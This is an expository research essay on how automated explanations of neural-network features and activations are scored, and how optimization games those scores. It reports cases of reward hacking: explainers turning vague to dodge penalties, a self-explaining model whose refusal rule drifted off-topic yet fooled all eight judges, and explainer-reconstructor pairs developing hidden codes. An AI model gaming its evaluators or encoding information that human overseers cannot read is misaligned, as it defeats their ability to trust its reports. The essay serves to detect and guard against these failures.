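The reconstruction reward kept improving throughout, but for math techniques and historical periods, quality rose and then fell, as Gao and colleagues found with reward models. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the explainer replaces information that contributes little to reconstruction with details that contribute more. Its texts were limited to 150 tokens, so including one detail left less room for others. For the two measures that stayed flat, they think the activations may contain little more to report.

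The same study shows how hard it is to repair a reward by adding another. Bazzani and Mossing tried penalizing false claims throughout training. False claims became rarer, but mostly because the explanations became vaguer. For a passage about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary explainer wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola. The explainer trained with the penalty described an academic event in a "likely university setting". When they instead rewarded accuracy only in a final 50 steps, claims became more accurate with much less vagueness, but the explainer became somewhat worse at reporting injected concepts.

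Training on reconstruction can also make descriptions reveal more about models outside the training set. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) trained an explainer on the differences in activations between an original model and its fine-tuned versions. This made the descriptions better at naming the secret words of fine-tuned models that the explainer had not seen in training.

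### When the model learns to fit its explanation

Pres, Ruis and colleagues at MIT (2026) also trained language models on explanations of their own behavior. In *Self-CTRL*, a model describes how it acts in a type of situation, separately acts in such a situation, and earns a reward if the description and the action agree. The researchers could train the explanation to match the behavior, the behavior to match the explanation, or both.

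In their first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B learned to produce coin flips for 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. It learned the stated probability for only 50 of them. Reinforcement learning then trained it to state the probability for another 40, using only its own flips as evidence. For a sequence with h heads and t tails, a stated probability p earned

[ h log p + t log(1 − p) ] / (h + t)

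If 70 of 100 flips are heads, stating a 0.7 probability of heads earns a reward of −0.61, while 0.5 earns −0.69 and 0.9 earns −0.76. The reward is highest when the stated probability equals the actual share of heads, so a vague or wrong statement can't raise it. On ten coins left out of this training, the R² between stated probabilities and flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, about as high as when the researchers supplied the true probabilities for the other coins.

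The second experiment used rules in ordinary language, such as one stating which requests about discrimination the model would refuse. Eight copies of the model, each prompted differently, judged whether a response followed the stated rule. At first, the explanations for every type of request tended to reduce to "be safe", which a judge could reconcile with almost any response. To counter this, Pres and colleagues asked for concrete criteria and gave the judges conflicting moral outlooks, so that they would disagree about vague rules.

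The rules became specific, but some covered the wrong topics. One request asked the model to search applicants' personal statements for minority candidates who might struggle with a university's traditional values. The original model had a rule against promoting discrimination but agreed to help, and scored 0. After training on explanations, its rule for that category prohibited suicide instructions, recipes for explosives and the exact addresses of public figures. The model still agreed to help, but now scored a perfect 1. The judges were instructed to reject any rule about a different topic, but all eight accepted this one. In this kind of training, the penalty for drift applied only to the model's responses, so it did not keep the rules close to their original content.

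The results on other tests are more favorable, though one of them shares this blind spot. In that test, Gemini read each rule and wrote a request that the model should refuse. Training the explainer raised the share of these requests that the model refused from 36% to 92%. But a rule that mentions only explosives and suicide passes easily, because it leads Gemini to write requests that almost any chat model would refuse. A better test used 400 borderline requests that Gemini had written without seeing the rules. Before training, the rules made Gemini slightly worse at predicting whether the model would refuse. After training, they removed 81% of the errors Gemini made without them. Even a rule that forbids only extreme requests can help here, since the reader can infer that the model will comply with the rest.

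Training the behavior instead changes the thing being explained, much as Bills and colleagues did when they adjusted a direction to fit its explanation. The share of attacks that produced harmful output fell from 15% to 0.5%, but the model's refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. Its rules also became less useful for predicting how it handled borderline requests. Training both the explanations and the behavior gave results in between, with 3.5% of attacks succeeding and the rules removing 66% of prediction errors. When both are trained, a higher consistency score can come from a better explanation or from a model that is easier to describe. Pres and colleagues warn that such training may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

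## Long labels that list or hedge

An explainer can raise its label's score by covering more possibilities, even when it has not identified what the feature responds to. A broad hedge, such as "technical or context-specific words", fits so much text that few examples contradict it. A list of alternatives, such as "tax law, sailing ships or the word *stop*", combines several guesses. A string of exact keywords covers only the words that activate the feature most strongly. Different scoring rules reward these three kinds of label, so each needs a different test.

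### Broad labels and random texts

Suppose a feature is active on one text in 1,000, and the scorer predicts whether each text activates the feature, as in detection. With a precise label, the scorer flags 16 of 20 activating texts and 0.02% of random inactive ones. With a broad label, it flags all 20 activating texts and 5% of random inactive ones. These numbers are invented, but the first test below uses the mix of 20 activating and 5 random texts that Transluce used to choose its labels.

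| Measure | Precise label | Broad label |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 20 activating and 5 random texts | 84% | 99% |
| Precision on ordinary text | about 80% | about 2% |
| Accuracy on 20 activating texts and 20 close negatives | 85% | 62.5% |

In the first test, the precise label leads to 21 correct answers out of 25 and the broad label to an average of 24.75. Five random texts are too few to reliably reveal an error that affects one text in twenty, since 77% of draws (0.95⁵) include no affected text.

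The ranking reverses on ordinary text. Among a million texts, the feature is active on 1,000. With the broad label, the scorer finds all 1,000 but also marks about 50,000 others as active, so only 2% of the texts it marks are correct. With the precise label, it finds 800 and wrongly marks about 200 others, so about 80% are correct.

Adding random texts puts the precise label ahead on accuracy only once there are about four for each activating text. Balanced accuracy, the usual summary for detection, doesn't correct the ranking at any ratio, because it gives the two groups equal weight. It is 0.90 for the precise label and 0.975 for the broad one.

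*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the underlying problem with a neuron that is active on pictures of pets. The test set contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect recall because it covers every pet, and the label "dog" has perfect precision because every dog activates the neuron. Neither measure alone identifies "pet" as the best label. Intersection over union does, by dividing the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one. It gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

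Oikarinen and colleagues devised two checks for scoring metrics. The Missing Labels Test removes a random half of the cases that a correct label covers, and the Extra Labels Test makes the label too general. A sound metric should give a lower score in both tests. Only five of 18 metrics passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. The researchers consider passing necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable.

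Correlation passed when computed on the whole dataset but failed with top-and-random sampling. The invented example shows why. If we treat each text as one yes-or-no prediction, the precise label's correlation over ordinary text is 0.80 and the broad label's is 0.14. On the 20 activating and 5 random texts, the precise label's correlation falls to 0.67, while the broad label's is usually 1.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that an active text gets a higher prediction than an inactive one, also failed. For yes-or-no predictions, AUC equals balanced accuracy if ties count as half, so detection scores have the same weakness. Asking people whether a label fits a feature's strongest examples is no safer, because it measures only recall.

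Some hedged labels score poorly under simulation because the simulator has to predict which tokens are active. For example, the label "technical or context-specific words" scored only 0.04 for the Transluce neuron that responds to fragments such as "ab". A broad label that names specific words, such as "the word *stop*", avoids this problem.

### Close negatives

In the last row of the table, 20 close negatives replace the random texts. The scorer wrongly says yes to 2 of them with the precise label and to 15 with the broad one. It now gets 34 of 40 answers right with the precise label and 25 with the broad one. On average, seven close negatives would be enough to put the precise label ahead.

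Ma and colleagues report that testing explanations on close negatives found by similarity exposed biases in existing interpretability methods. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) describes the main problem they identified as a bias toward recall in detection-style scoring.

Ma and colleagues also divide each explanation into structured components and refine it repeatedly with a tree-based method. They report that both the structured format and the tree-based explainer improved explanation quality. Combining this format with a stricter test makes sense because the test alone could push an explainer toward labels that cover only one of a feature's meanings, while separate components let the explanation include the others.

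McCann proposes using other features to find close negatives. For a feature f, the method finds the k features whose active texts overlap most with those of f. For each neighbor g, it pairs texts that activate only f with texts that activate only g. A language model reads the label of f and rates how likely each text is to activate the feature. The discrimination score is the share of pairs in which the f text gets the higher rating. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. McCann, who did not run the method, estimates that using eight neighbors with four pairs each would take about 32 times as much compute as one detection score.

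Close negatives lower the scores of even accurate labels when a feature has poor sensitivity, meaning that it is not consistently active on texts similar to those that activate it. According to the LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Tian and colleagues found that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. If a feature is active on only 60% of the sentences that mention a certain city, the other 40% are close negatives that no simple label can exclude. An optimizer may then add exceptions to the label that happen to match the test texts.

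Nearly identical features cause a similar problem for discrimination scores. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* finds that the features that contribute most to an autoencoder's activations are also more redundant. If two features do almost the same thing, the few texts on which they differ may have nothing describable in common. An explanation could then score highly on those texts with a distinction that the explainer made up.

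Accuracy on close negatives is also a poor guide to precision in ordinary use. In the example, the broad label fails on 75% of close negatives but only 5% of random texts. To estimate how often a reader would be wrong, a researcher needs to know how common each kind of text is.

### When a non-committal answer gets the reward

No published study seems to have measured whether feature explainers learn to hedge when the score allows it. A legal-reasoning experiment offers indirect evidence. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended on the number of case citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the response, regardless of whether the answer was right.

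On 320 test questions, the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%, and overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. Average response length rose from 107 to 193 words. Sahoo and Shenk also prove that never answering is an optimal strategy under such a reward if leaving out the answer does not change the features the reward counts.

The trained model may have left out answers because it learned to avoid committing itself, or because the length limit cut them off. The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, more than the 256-token limit allowed, and the instructions placed the answer at the end. By late in training, most responses filled the available space. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge both explanations, and they trained only one model with one random seed. When the trained model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training,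 but this is based on only about 35 answers.

A feature scorer, unlike this legal reward, checks predictions against real activations, so a hedge avoids a penalty only when the test texts don't contradict it. Sahoo and Shenk suggest penalizing responses that give no answer. Testing labels on close negatives has a similar effect, because a label then scores well only if it helps the scorer decide which of two similar texts activates the feature.

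### Lists of guesses and strings of keywords

A list benefits most from a generation score that takes the highest activation over several texts. Suppose each trigger that the explainer can name has a 0.2 probability of being right, independently of the others. A label with one trigger succeeds 20% of the time. If the generated texts cover every trigger in the label, a label with five succeeds with probability

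1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The score would treat "tax law, sailing ships or the word *stop*" as a success even if only "stop" were right.

If each text uses one trigger, scoring by the share of texts that activate the feature, instead of by the maximum, removes this advantage. Both labels then have an expected share of 20%. But a language model may put all five triggers in every text, and the list would again succeed 67% of the time. A stricter test would require one text per trigger and report each trigger's result separately.

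Detection can also miss wrong items in a label. If "sailing ships" is a wrong item and fits one text in 1,000, a sample of 100 random inactive texts has only about a 10% chance of including a match. Close negatives, which are chosen for their similarity to the activating texts, may not help either, because a wrong item may have nothing to do with those texts. The researcher needs texts written to match the suspicious item.

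The items in a keyword string are often all true, so texts written from each one will activate the feature, but the list is incomplete. Suppose a feature's average activation is 10 on "don't stop", 6 on "won't stop" and 0 elsewhere. Texts split equally between the two phrases average 8, but texts written only from "don't stop" average 10. A score based on the difference in mean activation therefore rises when the explainer drops "won't stop", a true part of the label. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this kind of metric failed their checks. The long keyword labels that *SAEExplainer* produces carry the same risk.

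Testing the label on weaker activations as well as the strongest would expose the missing case, as it did for the feature that responds to "buffer" and "Buffy".

### When a feature needs several clauses

Some labels are long because the feature has several meanings. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a hypothetical feature that activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A label shorter than "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" would be wrong, even though this one looks like a list of guesses. If a researcher draws 10,000 tokens independently, there is a 37% chance that none activates the feature, and then the test provides no evidence about either part of the label.

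The study found that features with a large share of the total activation tend to be less interpretable. In the median autoencoder, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input. Limiting each of them to one short description could misdescribe a substantial part of what the autoencoder represents.

*SAGE* tests each explanation separately before combining them, so clauses that seemed useful alone may overlap in the finished label. One way to test that label is to delete a clause, leave the other words unchanged, and rescore it on fresh texts.

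For example, suppose the label for the Socrates feature is "Socrates, Los Angeles, sailing ships or other well-known names". The fresh texts include 30 that activate the feature through Socrates, 10 that activate it through Los Angeles, and 40 close negatives about other philosophers and cities. With the full label, the scorer accepts all 40 activating texts but also 32 of the close negatives. We assume that it makes no mistakes when "or other well-known names" is removed.

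| Clause deleted | Accuracy from the full label | Accuracy after removing "other well-known names" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 100% |
| "Socrates" | 60% | 62.5% |
| "Los Angeles" | 60% | 87.5% |
| "sailing ships" | 60% | 100% |
| "other well-known names" | 100% | Already deleted |

In the first round, deleting "Socrates" makes no difference because "other well-known names" still covers him. A researcher who removed every clause that seemed unnecessary at this point would delete both correct ones, "Socrates" and "Los Angeles". It is safer to remove one clause, rescore the rest and repeat. In the second round, deleting either one lowers the accuracy, so both describe real cases.

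The clause about ships still makes no difference because none of the texts mentions a ship. The clause may be false, or it may describe a rare meaning that doesn't appear in the sample. To find out, the researcher can have a model write texts about sailing ships and measure the feature's activation on them. If the feature stays inactive on every text, the researcher should remove the clause.

Small changes in the score may be due to chance. A researcher can check by counting the texts on which deletion changes a right answer to a wrong one and those on which it does the reverse. If deletion had no effect on accuracy, the two kinds of change would be equally likely, and six changes would all go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. If a meaning accounts for 5% of the feature's activations, the researcher would need about 120 activating texts to expect six examples of it.

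The deletion test can't find a meaning that the label never mentions, and the edited label needs another set of texts for its final score. No published study seems to have tried this test on feature labels.

### What length limits and concise prompts lose

Length by itself seems to cause relatively few failures, though it is an easy target because it is easy to measure. *automating interpretability with agents 2* reports an evaluation in which 19 of 50 machine-written explanations failed. Only three failed because they were unclear or too wordy, while seven were not sensitive enough. The post attributes labels that are too broad or too specific to pipelines that use only the strongest examples, leaving out negative cases and weaker activations.

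A fixed word limit prevents very long lists, but it gives the explainer no reason to leave out a wrong guess when there is room for it. The limit can also exclude a real second meaning, much as the 150-token limit may have excluded useful information from Bazzani and Mossing's descriptions.

A cost per word applies at every length. The researcher chooses labels by

score − λ · (number of words)

where λ is the cost of one word. Suppose λ is 0.01 and a true clause covers an additional 5% of activating texts without adding errors. It raises balanced accuracy by 0.025, so the penalty removes the clause if it has more than two words. The hedge "technical or context-specific words" has only four words and loses 0.04. The more informative "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" has five and loses 0.05. The penalty therefore slightly favors the hedge.

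The minimum description length principle offers a less arbitrary penalty for length. It adds the bits needed to write a description to the bits needed to record whatever the description fails to predict. McCann notes that Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed evaluating sparse autoencoders this way, and the same calculation can apply to labels. Suppose a rare meaning appears in one text in 20,000 and an unpredicted activation takes about 16 bits to record. At ten bits per word, a true clause of six words takes 60 bits and saves more than that after four such activations, or about 80,000 texts on average. A false clause never saves as many bits as it adds. On a test set of 25 texts, however, the true clause would usually be rejected too. No published study seems to have tested a per-word penalty on feature labels.

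Some prompts already ask for concise labels. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes one that Neuronpedia introduced partly because long labels were slow to read and took up too much screen space. The prompt includes examples of concise answers and of padding to avoid, such as "tokens related to the word 'story'" where "story" would do. It reduced a 23-word label, which Lin considered somewhat inaccurate, to "sounds".

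The new method also gives the explainer more evidence, so any improvement in the labels isn't necessarily due to brevity. It shows the explainer the words that the feature makes more likely as the next token and the tokens that follow its strongest activations. For one feature, the old label mentioned locations, political words and code. The promoted words were all cities, so the new method labeled the feature "cities". That label may describe the feature's effect on the output well but omit information about what activates it. Lin warns that the method may miss subtle patterns over longer texts, though Neuronpedia had not yet found an example.

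Short labels are also less likely to identify a particular feature. McCann examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand, in about three words on average. The experts used only 235 different labels, and gave 101 features the label "plural nouns". On average, a label left about as much uncertainty as choosing among seven equally likely features. Some of this repetition may be harmless, because the features came from two models and many layers, and similar features can deserve the same label. But the short labels also omitted details. Of the 70 features for which the experts wrote notes, 39 had qualifications such as "mostly" or "except".

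McCann argues that selecting labels by detection score will favor generic ones. He can't test this with his data, because the experts were not optimizing a score. The result also depends on which score is used, since training *SAEExplainer* on a generation score made its labels for dissimilar features less alike. As a simple correction, McCann suggests dividing a label's detection score by the number of features with exactly the same label. An optimized explainer could avoid that penalty by adding a different meaningless word to each label.

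## Explanations that fit one scorer rather than the reader

A meaningless word can also raise a label's score directly if the scorer reacts to it. The scorer's predictions improve, but a person who reads the label learns nothing more about the feature. Some of these reactions are biases that a fixed scorer has from the start, and others are part of a code that an explainer and a scorer develop when they train on each other's output.

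### Words that a fixed scorer over-reads

Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on "stop" in "Please stop the car right there" and 0 on the other words. The simulator predicts 6 on "stop" and 3 on each word beside it when given the label "the word *stop*", for a correlation of 0.80. It predicts 6 on "stop" and 0 elsewhere when given "exactly the word *stop*", for a correlation of 1. A person would mark the same word with either label. These numbers are invented, but if a simulator consistently responded this way, best-of-k selection would favor candidates that contain "exactly" and could choose a worse label with that word over a better one without it.

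Quoting words in a label can have a similar effect. Suppose a feature responds to towns in Cornwall, and 18 of the 20 active words in the scoring texts are "Truro", "Penzance" or "Falmouth". A small simulator might identify only 12 of the 20 from the label "towns in Cornwall", but 18 from a label listing the three names. The list scores higher because the simulator only has to match strings. A person with a map would do better with the general label, which also covers St Ives and Bodmin. Quoting is still right for a feature that responds only to particular strings. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would need to look for active texts that don't contain the quoted words.

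The scorer stays fixed in both examples. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* measured how far optimization can go against a fixed scorer. It used natural language autoencoders, in which a reconstructor turns a description back into an activation. Replacing a true claim in the description with a false one often leaves the reconstruction score unchanged, though some false claims lower it. An adversary that edited the description to raise the score while keeping the false claim removed about 87% of the penalty for false claims.

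The same work tried to train an explainer to make more claims that the reconstruction depends on. Two training methods raised the reward, but a separate check of individual claims showed no improvement. The explainer had mostly merged and rearranged sentences, which changed the units the reward counted.

### A code that two models learn together

A learned code requires a reader that changes too. In each training step of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method, the reconstructor adjusts to the explainer's latest texts, while the explainer is rewarded for texts that the current reconstructor decodes well. Suppose the explainer happens to write "blue" slightly more often for activations about rivers. The reconstructor learns to treat "blue" as a sign of a river. This increases the reward for using the word, so the explainer uses it more, even if nothing in the original text is blue.

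*Train the Model, Not the Reader* looked for such codes in stories and marketplace descriptions built from templates, where the true content of every activation is known. It changed one claim at a time and measured the drop in the reconstruction score. If the drop exceeds a threshold, the reconstruction depends on that claim, whether or not the claim is true.

All five runs with standard training developed codes, meaning that the reconstruction depended on false wording. In the affected parts of the template, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on was 0.30 to 0.80 higher than the share of true claims. One code used a detail that the subject model had not yet read, so the activation could not have contained it.

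Replacing the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the pair's texts revealed the codes. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims still affected it, so the new reconstructor was not just worse at reading.

Evidence from a real language model suggests that the reconstructor relied on an explanation's general topic rather than on a code in its exact wording. A released explainer for Qwen-2.5-7B reached a reconstruction score of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score stayed high when the explanations were paraphrased but collapsed when their content words were masked. The reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims, though that figure is probably too low, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

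*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also found that a good reconstruction score gives little assurance that a description's details are correct. True descriptions scored better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but they scored better than fluent versions of the same description with one, two or four false claims only 56 to 64% of the time.

Even mostly false descriptions can support a good reconstruction. In *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, one explainer began with implausible descriptions and still wrote little else after training. Reconstructions from its descriptions explained 68% of the variance in activations, compared with 70% for an ordinary explainer. The reconstructor may have learned to decode a pattern in the false claims, or it may have relied mostly on correct quotations from the passage. Even the false starting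 descriptions almost always quoted the passage's last words correctly, and another explainer and reconstructor, trained from descriptions of the last token alone, reached 67%.

The ordinary meaning of an explanation can also affect what a reconstructor produces. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation partway through a poem, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and related words to match. They reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation. At sufficient strength, this changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

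A feature label is long enough to contain a code that identifies the feature, since distinguishing 131,000 features takes only about 17 bits. If the simulator only memorized an odd phrase for each feature, it would fail on features left out of training. A more general code, such as "blue" for anything about rivers, could work on new features too. Transluce's method includes a short version of the feedback loop that could produce such a code. Transluce trained its final simulator on the labels an earlier simulator had ranked highest, then trained an explainer on the labels the final simulator ranked highest. No published study seems to have looked for a learned code in feature labels.

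### An early check with human readers

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI considered whether an explanation might predict a neuron's behavior in a way that people can't interpret. Atkinson and Feucht call this concern "steganography". To test for it, Bills and colleagues checked whether people preferred higher-scoring explanations, and found that people did.

This is good evidence about the kind of explanations that people compared. The project prompted GPT-4 to write and read explanations but did not train the two roles on each other's output, so a learned code had little opportunity to develop. The check also provides little evidence about wording that was rare at the time and became common through later optimization.

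For example, suppose one label in 200 contains a phrase that the simulator badly overrates. A comparison of 100 pairs would include about one such label, too few to noticeably change how often people prefer the higher-scoring label. If labels with the phrase always score highest, one would be selected for about 12% of features under best-of-25 and about 39% under best-of-100. Training could make these labels even more common. Researchers therefore need to repeat the comparison on the labels that optimization produces.

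### Training explanations for a simulator

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had already tried training explanations to help a simulator. Their explanations concerned a model's answers to individual questions rather than its features. One dataset contained multiple-choice questions about common sense, and the other contained questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The simulator predicted the model's answer from the question and the explanation. It was T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters.

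An explanation can help a simulator by giving away the answer. For a question about what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, one of the choices was "exhaustion", and the explanation said that running too hard is likely to leave you exhausted. A simulator can match "exhausted" to "exhaustion" without learning how the model reached its answer. Hase and colleagues used the simulator to estimate that human explanations gave away the answer about 85% of the time on the common-sense questions and 97% on the sentence pairs. They don't consider this a fault in itself, but they wanted to measure what else an explanation contributes.

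Their adjusted score first subtracts the simulator's accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with it. It does this separately for explanations that leak the answer, meaning that the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone, and for those that don't. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) is the average of the two gains:

LAS = ½ (gain with leaking explanations + gain with non-leaking explanations)

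Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer. On these, the simulator gets 60 answers right without the explanation and 76 with it, a gain of 20 percentage points. On the other 20, it gets 10 right without the explanation and 8 with it, a loss of 10 points. Overall accuracy rises by 14 points, but the LAS is 5 because it gives the two groups equal weight.

Hase and colleagues then trained the model that wrote the explanations together with a simulator. The training objective rewarded explanations that helped the simulator and penalized those that gave away the answer:

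α log p(answer | question, explanation) − (1 − α) log p(answer | explanation)

In the main version, α was 0.8 for common-sense questions and 0.9 for sentence pairs. The table shows the results in percentage points.

| Task | Explainer given the model's answer? | LAS, ordinary training | LAS, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | No | −7.07 | −6.32 |
| Common sense | Yes | −1.31 | 3.08 |
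| Sentence pairs | No | −15.83 | −10.08 |
| Sentence pairs | Yes | 4.34 | 3.03 |

For common-sense questions where the explainer had access to the answer, the share of leaking explanations fell from 85.6% to 75.2%. The simulator's overall accuracy also fell, from 92.3% to 87.7%, although the LAS rose. A reinforcement learning version was unstable and had an LAS of −9.15 in the same setting.

Only the improvement from −15.83 to −10.08 was statistically significant, and even that improvement is doubtful. When Hase and colleagues repeated ordinary training with two other random seeds, the scores were −5.55 and −4.66, both better than the jointly trained model's. The experiment shows that the penalty can reduce leakage, but not that joint training reliably makes explanations more informative.

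The final scores would not have revealed a learned code either. Hase and colleagues evaluated the explanations with a separate, larger simulator, but they trained it on those explanations, so it could have learned the same code. The replacement reconstructor in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* was a stronger test because it had not been trained on the pair's texts.

Three of the researchers also took the simulator's place on 600 examples. Their judgments had a rank correlation with the simulator's of 0.53 for whether an explanation leaked, but only 0.29 for how much it helped. People and models were each better at predicting their own group's answers, by an average of 12.8 percentage points. These comparisons did not include the jointly trained explainers, and Hase and colleagues warned that joint training could increase the difference between human and model readers.

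Crowdworkers' ratings of explanations did not track LAS well. The strongest predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer, which suggests people may prefer an explanation for reasons other than how much it tells them. For instance, raters who see a label beside the texts that most strongly activate a feature might prefer a label that repeats words from those texts.

### When an explainer outscores its reference labels

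The explainers that Li and colleagues trained on Neuronpedia's labels raise the same question for features. The best explainer had a simulation score of 0.456, compared with 0.433 for those labels, a small but statistically significant difference.

Direct optimization against the simulator probably didn't cause the lead, because the explainer was trained only to reproduce the wording of the reference labels. It could still have learned what the simulator scores highly if the simulator had been used to select those labels. Li and colleagues' formula defines the reference label as the one with the highest simulation score, but they write that they downloaded the labels from Neuronpedia, and they mention no selection.

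The simulator could still have favored the explainer, because Li and colleagues trained it on Neuronpedia labels too. A model trained on many inconsistent labels tends to produce the most typical phrases. A simulator trained on labels from the same source may work best with those phrases, even if they are no more informative to a person than unusual ones.

Some evidence also points to real improvement. Li and colleagues inspected 100 cases in which a language-model judge found no similarity between the explainer's label and the reference. They attributed about 44% of these disagreements to poor reference labels, 27% to the explainer's mistakes, and the rest to the judge's errors or to features too rarely active to describe well. For example, Neuronpedia's label for a feature active on phrases such as "rather than" described technical terms about computation, while the explainer correctly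 described comparisons and contrasts. But these cases were only the most extreme disagreements, and a wrong reference label doesn't necessarily mean the explainer's label is right.

Two explainers can get similar scores from one judge but different scores from the simulator. Li and colleagues trained one explainer from the base Llama model and another from its chat version. The similarity judge gave their labels 76.0 and 77.1 out of 100, which is not a significant difference, but their simulation scores were 0.456 and 0.427. That difference is larger than the best explainer's lead over Neuronpedia's labels. The judge's scores may not reflect real differences in accuracy, or the wording may have affected the simulation scores. The best explainer probably corrects some bad labels, but the simulation score alone can't show how much of its lead comes from those corrections.

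### A second scorer with the same biases

Rescoring labels with another model can reveal a preference specific to one scorer, but only if the second model doesn't share that preference. In the earlier example of choosing from 25 candidates, the winner's lead on fresh contexts was 0.341, of which 0.236 was quality and 0.105 was scorer bias. Suppose a second scorer's bias varies by the same amount among the candidates and has a correlation ρ with the first scorer's bias. If the biases are jointly normal and independent of quality and luck, the second scorer will on average credit the winner with

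ρ × 0.105

of undeserved lead. With ρ = 0.8, this is 0.084, so changing the scorer lowers the winner's lead by only 0.021.

| Correlation between biases | Bias the second scorer also credits | Winner's lead under the second scorer | Visible drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.236 | 0.105 |
| 0.4 | 0.042 | 0.278 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 | 0.084 | 0.320 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.341 | 0 |

If the scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the lead on the second scorer is 94% as large as on the first, although only 69% of the original lead comes from quality. A researcher can't calculate the bias from the drop between scorers without knowing the correlation. Under the same assumptions, a drop of 0.021 could mean a bias of 0.021 if the errors are unrelated, or 0.42 if their correlation is 0.95.

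Two models from the same family often share training data and a tokenizer, so both might interpret the word "exactly" in the same way. This limits the reassurance from Transluce's comparison of two Llama simulators. A learned code is easier to detect, because a second model that never trained on the explainer's labels has had no chance to learn it, even if it is from the same family.

Switching to a scorer from a different model family can change the result considerably. On sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues measured a LAS of 4.31 for human explanations with T5-Base and −1.09 with RoBERTa-Large, which has a different architecture and training procedure. Either the T5 score overstated how much the explanations helped, or RoBERTa was worse at using them. The size of the drop under a new scorer therefore doesn't prove whether the original score was inflated.

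## Checks that the optimizer never sees

No single check can show how much of a label's score reflects how accurately it describes the feature, so a researcher needs several checks with different weaknesses. A check works only if it isn't used to produce the labels, because optimization favors labels that pass whatever tests it includes.

| Check | Error it can expose | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
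| The same scorer on held-out contexts | Luck in the choice of texts | The scorer's own bias |
| A held-out scorer | Bias that the two scorers don't share | Bias that they share |
| Close negatives | Labels that are too broad | Labels that are too narrow |
| Interventions on the feature | Labels that predict activity but not effect | Wrong accounts of what activates the feature |
| Human readers | Labels that only a machine can use | Rare failures, if the sample is small |

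A label that describes only a feature's strongest activations can pass all five checks if the test texts also activate the feature strongly, so the held-out contexts should include weak activations. Work on image models suggests that such a label can miss much of a feature's effect. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* measured the effect of switching off each neuron in an image classifier, one at a time. Of 50,000 images, the 100 that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect on the classifier's predictions.

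### One protocol for all three methods

The same protocol can test labels from selection, revision or training:

1. Remove duplicate documents, then divide the remaining documents into three sets, for proposing labels, selecting them and reporting results.
2. Draw the features at random, and fix the comparison before any optimization begins.
3. Give every method the same number of tries per feature.
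4. Set aside a scorer from another model family and of another kind.
5. Open the reporting set once, and score the final labels on it with both scorers.
6. Score the same labels again after shuffling them among the features.
7. Have people use a sample of the labels, and test interventions if anyone will rely on the labels to predict effects.

The same cookie notice or software license can appear on thousands of web pages. If duplicates are in both the proposing set and the reporting set, the explainer has already seen part of the test. Splitting the data by document instead of by excerpt keeps passages from the same article in one set.

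Software can leak test examples to the explainer without anyone noticing. EleutherAI's scoring package, delphi, resets the random seed to the same value before drawing the explainer's examples and again before drawing the test examples. Chen found that, as a result, the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature.

The reporting set must stay unused until the end because repeated feedback can fit labels to particular texts, as the bounds on context reuse showed. It should also contain enough texts to identify the best explanation reliably. When Chen scored existing explanations of 49 features on two halves of the same set of texts, the best-scoring explanation differed between the halves for 25% of features in one set and 31% in another.

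The choice of features can also bias the result. Van der Ben and colleagues found that requiring ten activating examples removed about half of the features on their larger subject model. An audit that used this rule would leave out many rare features, whose labels may be the hardest to get right.

The number of tries should count every candidate that a method writes along the way, even those it discards.

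The held-out scorer should use a different formula from the optimizer's scorer, because scorers that share a formula miss the same errors. If the optimizer used a generation score, which fails to catch labels that are too narrow, the held-out scorer could be detection on texts from the whole activation range. If it used simulation on top-activating and random texts, which fails to catch labels that are too broad, detection on close negatives would be a better choice. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* gives a related reason to use different models as explainer and simulator. A model that scores its own explanations may repeat the error that produced them.

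Shuffling the labels tests whether the scorer uses them at all. Chen cut windows at random positions from ordinary text, so a token's position revealed almost nothing about its activation. A commercial scoring model reached an average correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. It was clearly using the labels, though not necessarily as a person would.

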